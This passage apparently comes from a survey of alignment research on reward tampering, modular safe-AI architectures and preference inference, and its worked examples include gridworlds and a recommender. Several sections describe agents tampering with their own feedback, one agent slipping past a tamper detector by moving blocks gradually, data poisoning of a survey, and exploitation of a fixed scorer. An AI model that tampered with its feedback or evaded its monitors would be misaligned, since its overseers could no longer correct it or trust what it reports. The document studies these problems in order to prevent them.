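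If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, and so favours the same behaviour. But the uninfluenceable process may need odd reward functions. To match the child's two coin tosses, it needs functions such as one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical one.

### Treating the reward as a fixed fact

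One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to define the reward by what the user wants, which the agent cannot change, and treat everything the user says or does as evidence of it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning and count CIRL as an example. On the board with parameter tiles, a direct learner goes straight to a user it trusts. It has no reason to step on the tiles, since they don't affect what the user wants. It also wouldn't believe a source it knew to be unreliable.

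What the agent learns depends heavily on the likelihood, its model of how the user's behaviour relates to the true reward. The agent cannot check this model because it never observes the true reward. The designer has to choose the model, because behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that people usually choose better actions over worse ones. That assumption doesn't describe a user whom the agent has tricked or threatened, so an agent that relies on it could take a coerced answer as sincere. An agent with a different mistake in its likelihood could dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

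The agent also has an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for current-reward agents, the agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This could lead it to ask a polite question, but also to interrogate the user by force.

### The reward a safe policy would have produced

Armstrong and colleagues offer a second method, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time can write its own. An agent told to maximise the function that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by writing anything. In general, the designer picks a safe default policy $\pi$, and the agent estimates what the original learning process would have concluded under it:

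$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

They tested this in a small gridworld version of the career example, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right career.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
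|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second, the standard agent avoids both parents, stays undecided and takes the money. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, even though he is wrong half the time.

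The counterfactual agent has to predict what people would have done under the default policy, but it doesn't need a designer's model of how wants produce behaviour. It can learn to make these predictions from experience if people respond the same way in both cases. But it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can use. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

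### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Both of those methods need an agent that reasons explicitly about hidden rewards or alternative histories. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, look for a method that works with ordinary neural-network training. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating.

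Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1. If the agent instead draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, pressing the button adds 10 to the rating of whichever action it asked about. An agent that presses the button half the time then receives average ratings of 5 for the button and 6 for working, so training favours work. The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action, although the amount can depend on the situation.

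Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving the blocks. The approval ratings came from a network trained with access to the true reward.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
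| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The supervisor already considers long-term consequences when giving a rating, so the agent considers only the present step and has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

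These results come from a single task with two training runs per method, and the supervisor knew the right answer. Influence over a real supervisor is unlikely to raise every rating equally. For example, an assistant that makes its user's tastes simpler raises the ratings of the actions that suit those tastes, and decoupling doesn't protect against that.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

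A person's tastes and opinions present a further difficulty, since a designer may not be able, or entitled, to say which ones the agent should encourage. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such things "delicate": hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. They have the agent ignore any benefit it would get by changing them. In simplified form, it maximises

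$$\mathbb E\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value the delicate part of the world would have had if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the agent's action through the delicate part to the reward.

In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can shove that person into the river. A standard agent shoves the person and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent plans as if the person will still be on the path, and takes the long way. If the person is already in the river, perhaps because the agent shoved them by accident, the agent takes the short path.

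Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals work in a similar way, including decoupled approval, counterfactual rewards and current-reward optimisation, which holds the present reward function fixed. All of them need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Experiments alone cannot supply that estimate over more than one time step, so the designer must rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

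An agent with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In a second test, simulated users became more interested in whatever a recommender showed them. Three versions of the method slowed this change without much loss of accuracy, but preferences kept drifting, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. They also describe a case where a user's views are not stable in this sense. The content that most interests the user, given their present views, happens to be content that would radicalise them, so an agent with no incentive to change those views would still recommend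 it.

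## The view that the parts should be built as separate systems

All the designs so far put the reward, the beliefs and the decision procedure inside one agent, as LeCun does with his modules. A designer can instead divide the work among several systems that different people build, test and replace. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020; first circulated in 2018) proposes such a division to make algorithms "robustly beneficial". Its main example is a video recommender. Such systems make billions of decisions a day, so one that is right 99.9999% of the time still makes thousands of mistakes daily.

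### One recommendation, five programs

Hoang gives each program a person's name:

- Erin collects data.
- Dave uses the data to infer the likely states of the world.
- Charlie scores how desirable each of those states is.
- Bob turns the scores into a reward.
- Alice chooses actions and learns which ones bring the most reward.

Suppose Alice recommends a video about a vaccine to a million people. Erin gathers viewing records and a survey of the viewers. Dave uses these to calculate an 80% chance that the video left people better informed and a 20% chance that it misled them. Charlie scores the first state at +10 and the second at −50. Because Dave is uncertain, Charlie returns a distribution of scores, with an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If Dave had passed on only the more likely state, Charlie would have returned +10, and Alice would have learned to recommend the video more often.

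Charlie has to learn these scores from people. One method Hoang describes uses choices between pairs of options. If a person values option $i$ at $\theta_i$, the model says they will choose it over option $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. When people disagree, Charlie could use the median of their scores. Hoang would also like the scores to reflect the preferences people would like to have, since someone may keep choosing cat videos while wishing they wanted to watch mathematics.

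Bob could give Alice the average score of −2. Hoang thinks this is probably a bad idea, because Alice could then earn more by hacking Erin, Dave or Charlie. He suggests that Bob also penalise uncertainty, which would give Alice a reason to improve the data. For example, Bob could subtract a quarter of the standard deviation of Charlie's scores. The standard deviation here is 24, so the reward falls to −8. A survey that settled the question would remove the penalty and raise Alice's reward by 6 on average, minus the cost of the survey.

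Suppose the video's makers flood the survey with fake praise (a poisoning attack). The table shows what happens if Dave assumes the answers are honest.

| Program | With genuine data | With poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | Collects viewers' answers | Collects mostly fake answers |
| Dave | 80% informed, 20% misled | 98% informed, 2% misled |
| Charlie | Average −2, standard deviation 24 | Average 8.8, standard deviation 8.4 |
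| Bob | Reward −8 | Reward 6.7 |
| Alice | Recommends the video less | Recommends the video more |

Charlie, Bob and Alice work as designed in both columns. The penalty for uncertainty makes the attack more effective, because the fake answers make Dave wrong and also more confident. The attack raises the reward by 14.7 with the penalty, compared with 10.8 without it. Alice would gain just as much by faking the answers itself.

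Hoang suggests defences at several points. Erin could require digital signatures, although these show only who sent an answer, not whether it is true. Dave could consider the theory that someone has faked the survey, and the more probable that theory is, the less the survey changes the estimate. If the attackers also submit fake preferences, Charlie's median stays within the range of genuine scores as long as fewer than half the scores are fake. Many copies of Bob could outvote a few hacked ones. Alice could ask for help when uncertain, but this attack has removed the uncertainty.

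Hoang calls much of the roadmap speculative. He regards Bob's task as an open problem because nobody knows how Bob should measure the reliability of the other programs.

### Checkers that can block an action

Hoang's chain combines everything into a single reward, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a serious harm. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, keeps some requirements out of the reward. One program lists the available actions, another removes the illegal ones, and a third picks the most profitable action that remains. The system would never show a gambling advertisement to a minor where the law forbids it, however much the advertisement would earn. Holtman suggests writing the laws as explicit rules in an expert system because people can audit its reasoning. He notes that companies already use such designs routinely.

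*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for a quantitative guarantee of safety produced by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system must have, and a verifier provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system has that property in the world model.

Suppose the rocks-and-diamonds board is slippery, and the specification forbids any rock from entering the goal area. In the world model, a push moves an object either one or two cells. The verifier checks every position the agent could reach. It rejects an agent that would push a rock towards the goal area from two cells away, even if the rock would usually stop after one. The world model can leave out details such as the colour of the rocks, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification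 and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible effects.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a rock can in fact slide three cells, it may enter the goal area even though the proof is valid. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research vision paper, partly addresses this problem by proposing that agents learn models with measurable errors and keep verifying their behaviour as those models change. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of failure over ten steps is at most 1% in the model, and the model's probabilities for each step are wrong by at most 0.2 percentage points. The real chance of failure is then at most 1% + 10 × 0.2% = 3%. But this bound applies only if the error stays that small wherever the agent goes, and planners often steer agents into situations that their models predict badly.

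### A predictor without a goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building a system with no actor at all, which they call Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that explain the data and, like AIXI, favours short ones that fit it well. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ by averaging over the theories:

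$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_{T}P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $T$ is a theory. If two theories explain the data equally well, and a drug is certainly harmful under one and certainly safe under the other, the estimated chance of harm is 50%. Ordinary training might produce a model that relies on either theory alone and gives a confident answer.

Bengio and his colleagues argue that people could lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to report probabilities. Its training objective has one best answer to each question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Real training only approximates that ideal, so a goal could still develop by accident.

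In July 2026, researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper places two main requirements on training. First, the data must distinguish facts from claims, so a flat-Earth pamphlet enters as a record that someone claimed the Earth is flat. The predictor then has to explain why people say such things instead of learning to say them too. Second, training must never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. If the system needs to act, separate code handles the action. A guardrail withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

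Some answers affect whether they come true. For example, forecasting a bank run may cause one, and forecasting calm may prevent it. Either forecast could prove accurate if published, so accuracy alone cannot determine which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the surrounding code, which must use explicit rules that people can audit.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They consider harms that a predictor could cause only by underestimating risk in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. In simplified notation, the theorem says

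$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't show that either number is small. The paper argues separately that $R$ is small because few predictors would make the right combination of errors, and that $C$ is small because training doesn't reward those errors for the harm they cause. A critic can accept the theorem and still think that training might favour dangerous predictors for some other reason.

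The result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor towards harm, so it doesn't rule out every poisoning attack. The paper specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case resting on assumptions, which the team has proposed experiments to test. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. The safety case is therefore still an argument about a design and has no evidence from a large working system.

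### A reward model that people can keep and repair

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose making the reward model a separate product. In many current methods, the reward model and the policy develop together, so developers cannot easily reuse the reward model or correct it without retraining. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models, trains the policy directly on people's preferences and leaves no separate reward model to inspect. Malomgré and Simoens call the work lost in these ways "alignment waste".

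Their reward model learns from examples of expert behaviour, and from bad examples where these are available, without any agent acting in the world. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[g(L(s))\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{bad}}\big[g(L(s))\big]$$

$L(s)$ measures how closely a state $s$ resembles the expert examples, and $g$ turns that measure into a reward. Designers can later adjust $g$ without retraining $L$, for instance to penalise unfamiliar states more heavily.

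On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the expert examples might all show a diamond alone in the goal area. The reward model could then wrongly give a high score to a board with a rock beside the diamond, because it has never seen such a board. Malomgré and Simoens propose a repair cycle for such errors. Automated auditors search for boards with suspicious scores, a human expert confirms the error, and engineers patch the model. The patched model is then tested for new errors before the cycle repeats.

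Some reward models are easier to correct than others. If a model scores each board by comparing it with stored examples, engineers can correct it by adding an example, but such models often perform poorly on complex data. A deep neural network handles unfamiliar cases better, but editing it can make its other scores less accurate.

The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. It illustrates the repair cycle only in a toy three-dimensional world, where an audit finds one region with falsely high scores and a repair corrects it. The model rewards resemblance to what experts did, so it may give a low score to a good solution that no expert has tried, and repairs may not fix this.

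### What separate parts make possible

If the reward model is a separate program, people can test it before any agent uses it. Malomgré and Simoens imagine one organisation certifying a reward model for medical use and another certifying one for legal use. Developers could then reuse a certified model with each new agent.

Separation also helps investigators find the cause of a failure. If Alice keeps recommending a video that misleads people, investigators can give Charlie the true state of the world. If Charlie returns −50, its scoring is correct in this case, and they can then compare Dave's estimate with the facts. A single network that turned survey answers directly into recommendations might contain no readable estimate to check. However, Hoang warns that Dave's description of the world could run to billions of pages, so people cannot always understand a part even when it is separate.

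### Errors between the parts

Each part can pass its own tests while the whole system fails. A chain of five programs that are each right 99% of the time is right only about 95% of the time, if their errors are independent and any error spoils the result. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews research on every stage from observation to feedback and argues that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a system is safe, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

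It can also be hard to say which program is at fault. Dave might count viewers as "informed" when they remember what the video said, while in Charlie's scores, "informed" means that they believe what is true. Each program could meet its own specification, but the recommendation would still be bad.

People who favor separate systems can reply that a single system also has to interpret data and evaluate outcomes, and may make the same errors where nobody can see them. Designers can reduce these errors by having each program pass on probabilities instead of single guesses, as Dave does. Running several copies of each program also helps if the copies fail independently, but not if they all use the same poisoned survey.

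### A capable actor and a fixed scorer

Longer searches can exploit more of the flaws in a fixed scorer, just as they exploit more of the errors in a world model. If one plan in 10,000 earns a large undeserved score, an actor that examines 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that examines 100,000 is almost certain to. Hoang cites a stronger result, that when a measure's largest errors are extreme enough, the measure can become negatively correlated with the real goal as an actor pushes it higher.

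One reply is the repair cycle, in which engineers would keep correcting the scorer. But the auditors may have to search as thoroughly as the actor to find a flaw before it does. Bengio and colleagues likewise accept that their guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Hoang would have Bob reward Alice for improving the scorer, but Hoang doesn't know how to do this reliably.

Malomgré and Simoens also limit the damage by rewarding the agent only for changes in the score. Ignoring discounting, an agent earns 3 when it moves from a state with a score of 2 to one with a score of 5, and loses 3 when it moves back. This extra reward can guide the agent's learning without changing which long-term plan is best. A flawed scorer therefore cannot make a bad plan optimal, but if the main reward favours a dangerous plan, the extra reward cannot stop the agent even when the scorer is good.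 In that case, they would use the score as a strict penalty, which would make any flaws in the scorer matter again.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone can turn even a perfectly honest predictor into an agent with a short program. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the program would query the predictor for the move an expert would make to get the diamond into the goal area, carry out that move, and repeat with a new picture of the board. The goal comes from the query, and the program makes it possible to act on the predictor's answers.

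Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail to block dangerous questions and answers. This could stop ordinary users of a guarded service, but someone who controlled the predictor could run the same loop without the guardrail. The researchers therefore also call for security measures, laws and international agreements. The 2026 safety theorem doesn't cover agents built this way, so a developer still has to show that the loop, its goal and its guardrail are safe together.

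### The cost in performance

Division may also make a system slower or less capable. Hoang expects merging Charlie and Dave could save a lot of computing, because the same processing may help both describe and judge a situation. He also argues that a safety measure is useful only if developers adopt it in the most powerful systems, and they may reject one that makes those systems too slow or limits them too much.

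Bengio and colleagues reply that a separate world model could reduce the amount of real data an AI system needs. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, although playing the game well takes enormous computation. A system that learned the rules could generate as many practice games as its computers allowed. They argue that the same may be true in science, where a short theory can answer many questions. But they admit that systems with explicit world models have generally done less well when they had to learn the model, and that researchers have tested the proposed methods only on small, specialised theories. LawZero claims that there is no trade-off between safety and accuracy, but an accurate predictor could still be slower or more expensive than an ordinary agent.

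## The view that the parts cannot be fully separated

Every design so far assumes that an agent's beliefs, reward and decision procedure are distinct, even when one program contains them all. Some decision theorists and AI researchers doubt this. They argue that an agent's choices don't reveal its beliefs separately from its utilities, and that a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what the person wants separately from how well they pursue it. They also argue that an agent that is part of the world it acts on may be able to alter its own beliefs, reward or decision procedure.

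### Choices that fit two sets of beliefs

In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to work backwards from choices to beliefs. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy his axioms, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. On the usual reading, a person's bets therefore reveal how likely they think events are.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why that reading is wrong. The probabilities are unique only if a payoff is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world, and the agent's choices cannot show whether it is. Without that assumption, an observer can replace the probabilities $p$ with any others $q$ (as long as neither set contains a zero) and make up for it by rescaling the utilities:

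$$u_s(x)=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

Expected utility multiplies each utility by a probability, so the two changes cancel.

Suppose a diamond lies at either the left or right edge of a dim board, and the agent must decide where to search first. In one description of the agent, it gives each edge a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gives the left edge 0.8 and the right edge 0.2, and its utilities are multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the diamond is on the left and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it is on the right.

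| Chances (left, right) | Plan | Utility if the diamond is on the left | Utility if it is on the right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Search left first | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Search right first | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Search left first | 4.375 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Search right first | 1.25 | 15 | 4 |

In the second description, the agent is fairly confident that the diamond is on the left, but it cares four times as much about reward if the diamond is on the right. Each plan has the same expected utility in both descriptions, so we can't tell them apart from the agent's choices. New evidence doesn't help either, because a camera reading that doubles the odds that the diamond is on the right does so in both descriptions, and the plans are still ranked the same way in both.

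Baccelli borrows an example with two currencies to show how this could happen in ordinary life. Suppose an investor who cares only about dollars thinks an election is a toss-up. A euro will be worth one dollar if the first party wins and two dollars if the second party wins. A bet that pays a euro if the second party wins is therefore worth twice as much to the investor as a bet that pays a euro if the first party wins. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same to the investor whichever party wins will conclude that the investor gives the second party a two-thirds chance.

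The ambiguity can disappear if the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose one action leaves the chances at 0.5 and 0.5, and another changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing the first pair by 0.625 and 2.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2, as before. Dividing the second pair by the same numbers gives 1.44 and 0.04, which cannot be probabilities, so this rescaling no longer works. Baccelli proves that no other rescaling works either, provided the agent's actions produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that exerting this influence does not reduce the agent's utility, and that the value of a payoff in a given state does not depend on the action. Baccelli admits that the second assumption is a weaker version of the one it replaces, so the solution is only partial.

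The same proof covers some agents that have no influence over the state but follow a pessimistic rule, judging each action by the least favourable of several sets of probabilities. The probabilities they use also vary from action to action, which helps an observer infer their beliefs. This variation is absent when an agent maximises expected utility and cannot influence the state. How much an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs therefore depends on its decision procedure, and a pessimistic agent's choices may reveal a mixture of its beliefs and its dislike of uncertainty.

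### Probability and value in a single ranking

Savage's theory at least attaches probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory attaches both to propositions, which include the agent's own actions. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends". How good that would be depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely it is to lead to drowning.

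Let $P(A)$ be the probability of a proposition $A$ and $V(A)$ its value. The same ranking of propositions also fits these numbers:

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,(cV(A)+d),\qquad V'(A)=\frac{aV(A)+b}{cV(A)+d}$$

The constants have to meet three conditions. First, $ad-bc$ must be positive, so that the ranking isn't reversed. Second, $cV(A)+d$ must be positive for every proposition in the ranking, so that no probability is negative. Third, $cV(T)+d$ must equal 1, where $T$ is a proposition that is true whatever happens, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If $c$ is 0, the formula for $V'$ is the harmless rescaling of utility from the umbrella example and the probabilities don't change, but with any other $c$ they do.

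Suppose a diamond ends up either in the goal area, with a value of 1, or outside it, with a value of −1. The agent is equally likely to push the diamond or wait. The diamond has an 80% chance of ending up inside if the agent pushes it and a 20% chance if the agent waits. The last two columns use $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$.

| Proposition | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond ends up inside | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
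| The agent pushes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| The agent waits | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −0.86 |
| The diamond ends up outside | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The options rank in the same order in both value columns, so the agent pushes either way. But the second agent gives success a 75% chance instead of 50%, and it dislikes failure three times as much as it likes success.

Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* explains the formula by drawing each event as an arrow on a graph, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its value as the vertical one. The agent prefers the event whose arrow is further anticlockwise, and rotating the whole graph doesn't change its preferences.

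In Demski's example, a traveller in one of two equally likely worlds chooses between two paths. In Left World, the left path is worth +1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth +0.5 and the left path −0.5. The traveller should go left, because more is at stake in Left World. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still goes left, but now treats going left as evidence of being in Right World, giving that world a probability of about 75% if they take the left path.

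That is a strange thing to believe about a path. A commenter objected that someone can reject the second description if they know that their choice has no connection with which world they are in. Demski accepts that the correlation is weird, but replies that it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, and that axioms such as Savage's "cheat" to rule it out. The disagreement is about whether an observer may assume that the agent has sensible beliefs about cause and effect, which would mean no longer relying on preferences alone.

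The probabilities are unique if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, because any $c$ other than 0 would then make some probability negative. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* likewise separates a case where preferences determine the probabilities from one where these transformations apply. The original rocks-and-diamonds game falls into the ambiguous case, because its total reward over ten steps can't go above 10 (one diamond inside throughout) or below −30 (three rocks).

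### Scoring a whole world

The expected-utility formula starts with a utility for each outcome, and in principle an outcome includes everything the agent might care about. Demski argues in a comment on the same post that people can compare events fairly easily but find it almost impossible to compare descriptions of complete worlds. He thinks it is more practical to give an agent an expected value for every event, with no underlying utility function. Bolker's axioms go further and exclude complete worlds, since they require every proposition to be divisible into more detailed ones.

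On this account, the value of "the diamond is in the goal area" depends on the agent's beliefs, so a designer can't set it once and leave the agent to improve those beliefs. If the agent learns that diamonds in the goal area usually attract thieves, the value falls, even though nobody has edited the agent's goals.

A designer could reply that the agent's deeper goals haven't changed, and that the fall in value comes entirely from the new information about thieves. To keep goals and information apart, the designer needs a description of outcomes that already includes everything relevant. Broome thinks that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates, so he treats the objection as strong but not necessarily conclusive. For a closed game, the description is easy to write. Demski admits that his own approach has a drawback, since it requires the agent to have preferences between any two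 events, including events it cannot affect.

Other theorists see an advantage in treating beliefs and values together. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey-Bolker framework to agents that refine their values as well as their factual beliefs. Its theorem about the benefit of refining values is modelled on the standard result that free information is worth having.

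### Behaviour that fits any reward

Observers face a similar problem when they try to separate a person's reward function from their decision procedure. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an AI system that can already predict exactly what a person would do in every situation. Further observation would add nothing, so the system only has to work out what the person wants.

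They represent the person's decision procedure, with all its biases, as a planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every situation. The AI system has to find a pair for which

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Any reward function can fit a policy $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. The table shows this for a user who pushes diamonds into the goal area and keeps rocks out.

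| Explanation of the user | Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants diamonds and acts sensibly | Picks the best action | +1 per diamond, −1 per rock | Bring in diamonds |
| Wants rocks and gets everything backwards | Picks the worst action | −1 per diamond, +1 per rock | Bring in rocks |
| Wants nothing and follows a routine | Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

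All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Another pair, which fits any behaviour, gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. This implies that people never make mistakes, so someone who locks themselves out of the house must have wanted to be outside.

The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, and an observer can resolve much of the rest by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But if the person's rationality is unknown, watching them in more environments may never settle whether they want diamonds or rocks. If the helper can't rule out any reward function, it faces the problem Everitt and colleagues found with corrupted rewards, where no policy is guaranteed to avoid a large loss.

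*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the two researchers, compares this to choosing between general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data could change their relative probability. A physicist can use either theory to make predictions, but the choice matters to a helper because the explanations in the table call for different actions.

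### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the wrong pairs are among the simplest.

Given the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's behaviour, a short program can recover the policy by feeding the reward function to the planner. Another short program can turn that policy into the "follows a routine" pair by writing a planner that always returns the policy and setting every reward to 0. The routine pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. Similar steps produce the pair in which people always want exactly what they do.

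The "gets everything backwards" pair is even easier to construct. It is the sensible pair with minus signs in front of the reward and the planner, so it is almost the same length. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the helper almost no reason to think that the user wants diamonds instead of rocks.

The proof applies to any programming language in which these conversions are short. Someone could invent a language that encodes the correct pair as a single character and makes everything else extremely long, but they would already need to know the correct pair.

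Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is probably much longer than the wrong ones, because it would have to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it varies. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are rational, and the same person can give different answers depending on the order of the questions. The policy alone does not determine whose judgement to use, so the correct pair has to contain that extra information.

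Even without the conjecture, simplicity fails to exclude the wrong pairs. The conjecture adds that simplicity would actively favour them.

People still often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough for an AI system to infer the rest from data.

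### When the assumption is wrong

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they make random mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that this assumption can fail because many human errors are systematic. If someone repeats the same mistake, an observer who makes this assumption starts to treat the mistake as a preference.

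Suppose a user wants diamonds but can't tell them from rocks in poor light, and pushes in three rocks. An AI system initially considers it equally likely that the user wants diamonds or rocks, and assumes that users push the wrong object 20% of the time at random. The probability of pushing three rocks is $0.2^3=0.008$ if the user wants diamonds and $0.8^3=0.512$ if the user wants rocks. The system's probability that the user wants diamonds therefore falls from 50% to 0.008 / 0.520, or about 1.5%.

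Now suppose the system also allows a 10% chance that the user mistakes each kind of object for the other.

| Rocks the user has pushed in | Chance the user wants diamonds, assuming random mistakes only | The same chance, allowing for a 10% risk of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 10% |

With the first assumption, the system becomes more and more certain of the wrong answer. With the second, it settles at 10%, the figure its designer put in, and more observations would not change this, because a confused user who wants diamonds behaves exactly like a clear-sighted user who wants rocks.

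Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also needs a normative assumption, in its model of how the human chooses. One method lists particular biases and infers them together with the preferences. Evans and his colleagues did this for people who plan only a short way ahead or who discount the future inconsistently. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Both methods can correct an observer who is wrong about the details of a person's biases. But the first method's list of biases and the second's starting point are still normative assumptions.

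### An agent inside its own world

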